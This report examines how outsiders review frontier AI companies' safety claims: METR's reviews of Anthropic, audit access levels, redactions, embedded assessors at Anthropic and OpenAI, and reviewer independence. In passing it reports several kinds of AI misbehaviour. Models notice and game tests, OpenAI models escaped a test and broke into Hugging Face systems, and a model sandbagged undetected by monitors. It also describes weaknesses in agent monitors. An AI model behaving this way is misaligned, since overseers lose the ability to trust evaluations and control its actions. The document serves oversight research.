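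An assessor who starts from scratch on the chatbot from the first section would probably think of a thief copying the model before thinking of either of the developer's failure rates. The counter-cases written against DeepMind's argument were a step toward this kind of assessment, but they were still replies to DeepMind.

An assessor who starts from scratch can also ask several companies the same questions, including companies that have never published an argument about the risk. The companies' own reports are hard to compare because each company defines the danger differently.

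However, this approach requires the assessor to have confidential access to every company, and an assessment of a single month soon goes out of date. Such an assessment also doesn't commit the developer to anything, so the developer can dismiss an outsider's argument as a misunderstanding of how the company works. By contrast, when Anthropic writes down why it thinks a model is safe, a reviewer can hold the company to those reasons and look for where they fail.

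METR also wrote the Frontier Risk Report, so it chose the evidence and would like its own argument to hold. Someone else should challenge that report as METR challenged Anthropic's.

### The objections that recur

METR's most persistent objection concerns evaluation awareness. It was a significant issue in 2025, one of the two major objections to the report on Opus 4.6, and a limitation that Anthropic itself listed in August 2026. It recurs partly because it is hard to fix. More capable models are likely to be better at noticing that a situation is artificial, so the test becomes less informative as the stakes rise.

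METR has also repeatedly complained that Anthropic cannot show the limits of its models' abilities. In October 2025 it recommended that the company develop ways to estimate an upper limit on what models could do in tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. Four months later, Anthropic was relying on the survey of 16 people.

METR did not send Anthropic its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report until 25 February, so the survey in the February Risk Report can't fairly be called a failure to listen to METR's criticism of surveys. But Anthropic had known since October that it needed better evidence. METR believed that suitable tests for the models of early 2026 were still feasible, so this problem seems to have been more a matter of effort than the first problem was.

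Another complaint is that Anthropic rarely specifies what would prove it wrong. In 2025, METR asked which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. In 2026, it asked for falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. For instance, Anthropic might have predicted that the model would finish fewer than 5 of 50 specified projects that take a skilled engineer a week. Anyone with access to the model could have tested this. A statement that a model has limits to its ability to carry out complex long-term plans is much harder to refute.

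### Whether a review ever reversed a conclusion

None did. METR accepted Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk all five times, even when it rejected the argument for it.

The simplest explanation for METR's agreement is that Anthropic was right. METR had tested many of the models itself, and in 2025 it considered Opus 4 too limited to be a serious threat, whatever its motives.

But METR's agreement in 2026 also depended on evidence available only after the model's release. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR was somewhat reassured by several weeks of public use without a major incident. This is fairly good evidence that the model was not reckless, but weaker evidence that it had no hidden goals, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also have caused no major incident in those weeks.

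The May review's judgment of the section on automated research depended on later evidence. A reviewer who had to judge that section before Opus 4.6 came out, using only Anthropic's evidence, would probably have rejected its conclusion. That would have been the first reversal, and Anthropic could still have delayed the release.

The choice of which risks to review also matters. All five reviews dealt with misaligned models or automated research, and none with biological weapons. Yet the lapse in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons later led the company to raise its estimate of the risk in February.

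## What reviewers may see and what they may publish

Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon. But to check whether the developer trained the chatbot on the test questions, a reviewer must see the training data, and the developer decides whether to show it. The developer often also has a say in how much the reviewer may publish.

### What each kind of evidence can test

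In the chatbot example, the developer claimed that the chatbot refuses at least 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. A reviewer can test this by typing in requests and reading the answers. Answers are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may have the ability and not show it. The model's written reasoning helps somewhat, because the reviewer knows to distrust a result if the model wrote that the question looked like a test. The reviewer learns little when the reasoning contains no such remark, since training may have taught the model to leave such remarks out.

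A reviewer can run stronger tests with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For example, they could retrain the chatbot to stop refusing and then see what it knows about weapons, as someone who stole the weights might. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. A reviewer can compare checkpoints from before and after safety training to find out whether the chatbot lost dangerous knowledge or only learned to refuse.

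Other claims concern what the company did. Reviewers can check the training data for leaked test questions, and the logs for whether the filter was running and how many times the team repeated a test before reporting a result. They may learn from internal documents why the team dropped the textbook questions. In interviews, they can learn things that nobody wrote down, as when METR asked questions and uncovered a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about how they had trained a model's reasoning.

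In 2024, many outside reviewers could only send a model queries and read its replies, which is known as black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors should also have access to the weights, known as white-box access, and to documents, code and data from the company. The argument has since gained support, but in January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Casper co-wrote, still found that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products.

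How much access a reviewer needs depends on the kind of review. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes several. To repeat a developer's test, a reviewer may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to get. To judge whether the test was well designed, a reviewer needs only its documentation, but would miss a bug in the software that ran it. To judge the whole safety argument, a reviewer needs the risk analysis, the evidence and the thresholds behind the decision.

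### AI Assurance Levels

A reader of a published review needs to know how much the reviewer could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express this.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | How much the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the option to turn off filters, and a few internal documents | Finds dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but largely takes the company's word for the rest |
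| 2: moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, safety cases, and interviews across the company | Finds sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but could miss sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Finds most concealment, but could miss a very sophisticated deception |
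| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | Aims to rule out any significant deception |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. A level 3 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It predicted that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but according to the paper they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if significant investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in wider access.

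METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 probably belongs near level 1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee, according to METR (2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access to the model, and it could see the model's reasoning. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, so the evaluation could hardly have exposed a serious misstatement by the company.

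### Who controls the text

A redaction right lets a developer remove confidential material from a review, editorial control lets it change what the reviewer wrote, and a veto lets it stop publication. In the autumn of 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's work under each of these arrangements.

For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. They disclosed the veto at the top of the review, noted that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and expected different terms in future.

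Disclosing whether the company changed a review is useful, but it doesn't reveal which reviews the company vetoed. If a company commissions five reviews and suppresses the two harshest, the public sees only the three milder ones, each with an accurate note that the company changed nothing.

METR had better terms for the reviews it published in November. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Under these terms, a developer can't withhold evidence secretly, so readers can choose to trust the affected findings less.

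However, a right to comment on redactions covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the rest out. Future terms should also let the reviewer comment on such omissions, since a company can avoid redactions by writing a vaguer report.

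### METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration

In METR's largest published study of a single company, its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

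The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staffing figures, surveys and the test scores of released and unreleased models. METR says it also had access to data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR called this access "unprecedented", though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

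METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear goals, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR calculated that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

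The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't include uncertainty about METR's method. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (barely any acceleration) to 2.9. When it included models from other developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

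METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

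Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is fair for a one-line summary, but readers could easily take it to cover everything the systems do, when METR had measured mostly test scores.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

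The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the argument for the 1.9 figure and see how much the figure changes with the method. But anyone who repeats the 80 percent figure is relying on METR's judgement, because METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are missing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes this omission in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

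The redacted evidence is not necessarily stronger than the published evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it is, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. Experts who read the unredacted version might be more convinced of the doubling, or they might argue over evidence that outsiders cannot currently debate.

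It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want the figure to be high or low. It might prefer a low number because a doubling could bring extra obligations under its safety policy. But the company has also filed to go public, and investors may like hearing that its research is speeding up. Given these mixed motives, readers would normally check the evidence.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with what the company told the public. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of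 2 overall".

METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The difference matters because 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. A reader of the public version could have pictured an acceleration of 1.3, while the company thought it might already have passed 2. Publishing the words "roughly two" could not have helped a rival build a better model, so commercial secrecy does not explain the choice.

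### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept, because if a reviewer of the chatbot published the exact requests that got past its filter, attackers could copy them.

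The second is partly about profit, but there is a safety argument too. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is already advancing too fast, publishing the methods behind a doubling in speed would make the problem worse. A larger acceleration strengthens this argument, because a rival would gain more by learning how Anthropic achieved it, but it also gives the public a stronger reason to want the evidence.

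Sharing secrets with a reviewer carries a risk even if the reviewer publishes none of them, because attackers can steal them from the reviewer. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

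### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She was writing in a personal capacity, six weeks before the acceleration assessment came out. She wrote that outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

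She gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what each publishes. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and they have less to gain from speed. If evaluators have to show their evidence, others can tell which are competent and which are too friendly to the company.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's 16-person survey supports the last of these. Anthropic had published that five people changed their answers after it went back to them, so any reader could see why METR was worried. If Anthropic had published only the final count, and METR only its opinion that the survey was weak, nobody else could have judged which was right.

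Cotra's first reason conflicts with Anthropic's, because she wants companies to learn from one another's evidence and Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to stop them from doing so. Each reason can be right for some material. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly help rivals to be safer, while a list of its most effective training methods would mostly speed them up. The acceleration assessment is one of the hard cases between these two, because its evidence about speed also concerns how to go faster. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and in a report on an earlier incident her own team explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

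A developer can also show the evidence to a few more people without publishing it. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic refused to supply the redacted material, though it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

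Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. In the United States, Mowshowitz similarly thinks Congress should demand the full version of the assessment. He would have liked fewer redactions in the public version but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all.

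Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated concern is rival developers, who would see a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it. That risk is real, but Anthropic already accepted it when it let METR's staff see the data. A committee of politicians may not be able to judge the evidence alone, so it would need an expert adviser to read the full version and report whether METR's conclusions follow from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

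### Access is not evidence

Even complete access would not guarantee a good review. After several leading companies had promised to let evaluators into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. For example, QinetiQ signed off the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. An announcement that an independent company had full access to the safety case would have reassured people without giving them any information about the aircraft.

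Reviewers' access produces evidence only if someone else can assess their finding and the method behind it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's access to Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). By this standard, METR's 1.9 figure is reasonably good evidence, its 80 percent figure is an informed opinion, and the abandoned check on computing power is not evidence.

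METR depends on developers for future access, and it criticised the redactions in the assessment while acknowledging that doing so could put that access at risk. A reviewer with less reputation to protect, or fewer other companies to study, might have said less, and the public would have had no way to notice.

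## Outside assessors working inside the company

METR's acceleration study was an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Most earlier outside evaluations tested a model remotely, shortly before its release. Such tests can miss dangers that arise while the developer is building the model or using it internally.

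In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo specialises in testing models for scheming and wants to be an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is still hard to dispute, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development.

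### How an embedded assessment runs

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven questions for a developer and its assessors to settle before they begin: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to alert about serious problems.

Suppose the chatbot's developer also uses AI agents to write code for its next model. A second AI system, called a monitor, checks what the agents do and warns staff about anything harmful. The developer claims the monitor makes the agents safe to use.

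The assessors and the developer first agree on the scope. Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit them, and the alignment of the models themselves. Monitoring alone needs several checks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitor covers 90 percent of what the agents do and flags 80 percent of the harmful actions within that coverage, but staff respond to only half of its warnings in time. If these rates are independent, the company would stop only 36 percent of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). If the developer published only the 80 percent figure, readers could greatly overestimate how many harmful actions are stopped, even though the figure is accurate.

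To assess alignment, the team could examine checkpoints from different stages of training. During one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 model went from writing that it might be in a test in 2 percent of cases to doing so in more than 20 percent. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down, so an assessor who sees only the finished version might never see them. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to ask the developer's researchers whether their current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

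Assessors can test systems directly, talk to staff and read documents, and these methods are most useful together. In the example, an assessor might read in a policy document that the monitor covers every agent, then hear from an engineer that one team runs its agents through a different tool. The assessor could then run a harmless test action through that tool and check whether the monitor records it.

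Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors be present continuously, because models, permissions and monitors change too quickly for occasional visits to keep up. Other industries already do this. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, and every American nuclear power plant has at least two resident inspectors. Assessors who stay for years may become too friendly with their hosts, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' co-workers from elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

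Until a continuous presence is possible, they recommend regular visits that last long enough to answer the assessors' questions, plus extra visits after a serious incident or a major change. Visits at the developer's invitation are easier to arrange, but a developer may invite assessors only when it expects favorable findings.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If assessors ask for more, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. The contract should protect assessors from lawsuits over good-faith testing. In return, they would work on company laptops, let the company log what they do, and accept limits on what they take away.

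The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not acted on. The developer could redact sensitive details, but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. It would publish a plan for responding and name a senior employee responsible for the response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board.

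Developers have reasons to hesitate. Assessors in the building may overhear commercial secrets, and a court might order them to hand over their records. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company that accepts it takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. That seems likely, but in September 2026 they had evidence from only two short assessments.

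### The first two assessments

METR carried out the first such review in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. According to METR (2026), the employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

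Some of the agents' activity went unmonitored, and the monitors did not reliably recognise harmful behaviour in the rest. METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is probably the best evidence so far that assessors with inside access can find problems that others would miss.

The exercise was still narrow. METR's public account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, which was the weakest step in the example above. The employee wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, but only some of METR's staff saw a redacted version, so few people outside Anthropic could check the work.

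In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but stayed six, partly because they needed to clarify questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, far more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The AI agents were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credits.

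The investigators concluded that one of the models' main motives was to find out how the test was scored. This matters for any safety argument that relies on test results, because a model preoccupied with its score may behave quite differently when it does not expect to be scored.

But the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 percent of the agents' activity. OpenAI could also redact almost anything that was not already public. The investigators disclosed these limits, so readers can at least see that the inquiry depended heavily on the records OpenAI supplied.

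### The September pledges and Anthropic's assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

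On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

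On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic could require redactions but could not veto the team's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with several other groups, including Hugging Face. SecureBio could cover biological weapons, which none of METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments addressed.

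The main results from Anthropic's arrangements so far are METR's acceleration study and the accompanying METR review, both from 5 November. Deeper access let METR compare the company's public and private estimates of its own acceleration. But Anthropic could have emailed the private report, so this comparison supports giving assessors access to confidential documents more than it supports having them on site.

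### OpenAI's four assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI set out four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a bad safety argument, because the people relying on it need to know as soon as possible.

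OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced four assessors on 16 November. They have different jobs and different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Size, length and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the safeguards on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns |
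| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of monitoring has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

METR's assignment is the most open-ended, but it is limited to one training run. Its staff will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and they can change direction as they learn more.

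Goodfire's role is closer to technical help. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as looking a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may well make the models safer, but a team that has helped debug a training run would find it awkward to argue later that the run went wrong. British defence auditors are not allowed to design the equipment they assess, for much the same reason.

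Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause.

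OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. More importantly, Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face incident involved internal models, so the public could miss the kind of finding that led to these assessments. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can still act on unpublished findings.

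### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the clearest example of challenge among the four, because its team will try to verify or falsify specific claims about safety. The subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms on itself or its successors. In plain terms, the claims are:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Models do not attempt subversion even in tough tests designed to provoke it.
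- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case spent a lot of time working out what DeepMind was claiming, but Apollo can start looking for counter-examples immediately. A training task that scored a model higher for disabling a monitor would disprove the claim about training, and a recorded attempt at sabotage would disprove the claim about internal use. Assessors could test detectability by telling a model to plan something in secret and checking whether the monitors catch it.

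Verifying the claims is much harder than falsifying them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in every million records of internal use contains an attempt at subversion, and Apollo searches 100,000 records chosen at random. Even if it recognised every attempt it saw, it would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. If it recognised only half of them, that chance would rise to about 95 percent. Finding nothing would therefore reveal little about the millions of records Apollo hadn't searched.

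The other claims therefore depend partly on the one about detectability. If models can hide their reasoning, searching it for plots is less likely to find any. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in tests without alerting even monitors designed to catch this. A model that can hide its intentions when told to will not necessarily do so on its own, but the result gives some reason to doubt detectability.

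Apollo also depends on what OpenAI shows it. For the first of the assessment's two stages, OpenAI has promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes to training, and examples of behaviour its monitors flagged. It will also provide computing power for Apollo's own tests and researchers who can explain the material. This is a lot of evidence, but if OpenAI chooses which training data to share, Apollo's failure to find a bad incentive in it would be weaker evidence about the rest.

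Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain such limits in public, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". One of Apollo's two reports will cover training, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detectability. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

### What assessors learn from staff

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing anything based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

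Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that the monitor was off for a weekend in August. The assessor could look for a gap in the monitor's records and report it. If the records were unavailable, the assessor could ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, the public report might note that Apollo had asked for a formal statement about monitoring and hadn't received one.

A fair argument for the rule is that an engineer may be wrong or may know only some of the facts, while a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy.

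Staff are most useful to assessors when nobody has written the information down. The lapse in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, left no record in the usual place. If an assessor had heard about it only from an employee, though, a company with Apollo's terms could have kept the details out of the report. Readers would know something was missing, but a refusal to attest could mean either a serious lapse or a misunderstanding.

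OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to by approving certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under those conditions, an employee with a complaint about a manager's decision may well say nothing.

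### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Several researchers think it hasn't. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Charnock and colleagues had listed such messages among the evidence that embedded assessors might use.

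Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he is not a neutral source. But Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with the company, also writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

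OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

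The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with small pilots while standards are unsettled, but it doesn't excuse falling short of Altman's promise of employee-like access, because the lack of standards was just as obvious when he made it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate agreement, without mentioning Altman's promise. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything and it chose credible partners.

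Even METR's access at Anthropic was not literally "employee-like", because METR could not freely use the company's internal systems. Access is better judged by whether assessors can see enough to test the particular claim in front of them. A narrow assignment could be enough for Transluce to judge a set of alignment tests, but not to find a danger that nobody at OpenAI had thought of, because an assessor would first have to know which documents and people to ask for.

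None of OpenAI's four assessors had published findings from these pilots by early December 2026. Transluce was only due to begin that month, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run until at least March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

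## Who chooses, pays and protects the reviewer

In British defence, the ministry buying the equipment appoints the person who audits the contractor's safety case. In AI, the company under review usually picks its own reviewer, sometimes pays them, and decides whether to give them access again. Even a competent and honest reviewer may therefore have reasons to be lenient.

### Five kinds of dependence

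Money is the most familiar source of pressure on a reviewer. A reviewer who depends on fees from the chatbot's developer may lose them after a harsh report, and so may describe a fatal flaw as "an area for further work". Reviewers can refuse the company's money, or a third party can collect it and pay them.

Selection can distort the result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose ten experts have read the chatbot's safety case, and seven think it inadequate. A reviewer picked at random would have a 30 percent chance of approving it, but a developer that knows the experts' views can guarantee approval by picking one of the other three. The remedy is to let someone else choose the reviewer, or at least veto the developer's choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto the reviewers the company picks for its Risk Reports.

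Reviewers also depend on continued access, because an organisation that studies unreleased models has little to study if developers shut it out. This dependence can influence a review even if the developer makes no threats. A contract can help by fixing the length of the review in advance and requiring the developer to give public reasons for ending it early, though a legal right of entry would help more.

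Social ties are common in AI safety, a small field where many people have worked or studied together. Reviewers find it hard to write that a friend's work is inadequate, and they can easily accept the friend's explanation without checking it. Anthropic's policy therefore excludes individual outside reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff. A milder rule would require reviewers to disclose the tie and have an unconnected colleague check their work.

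The last kind of dependence is on a future employer. Developers hire people with the same skills as reviewers, and a reviewer who hopes to join one next year may not want to annoy the people who would interview them. The standard remedy is a cooling-off period between the two jobs. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. In AI, a long ban might deter good researchers from becoming reviewers by closing off so many of the field's jobs. A lighter measure is to have a colleague check the reviewer's work, as METR did in its acceleration study.

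### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on such rules comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain plants had to submit regular pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups. For 240 plants, the old system continued. For the other 233, they changed several things at once:

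- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that auditors could not win business by being lenient.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. The plant could not withhold it, and it was large enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- They sent technicians back to a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
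- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The plants were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups should have been similar at the start, and the new rules most likely explain later differences.

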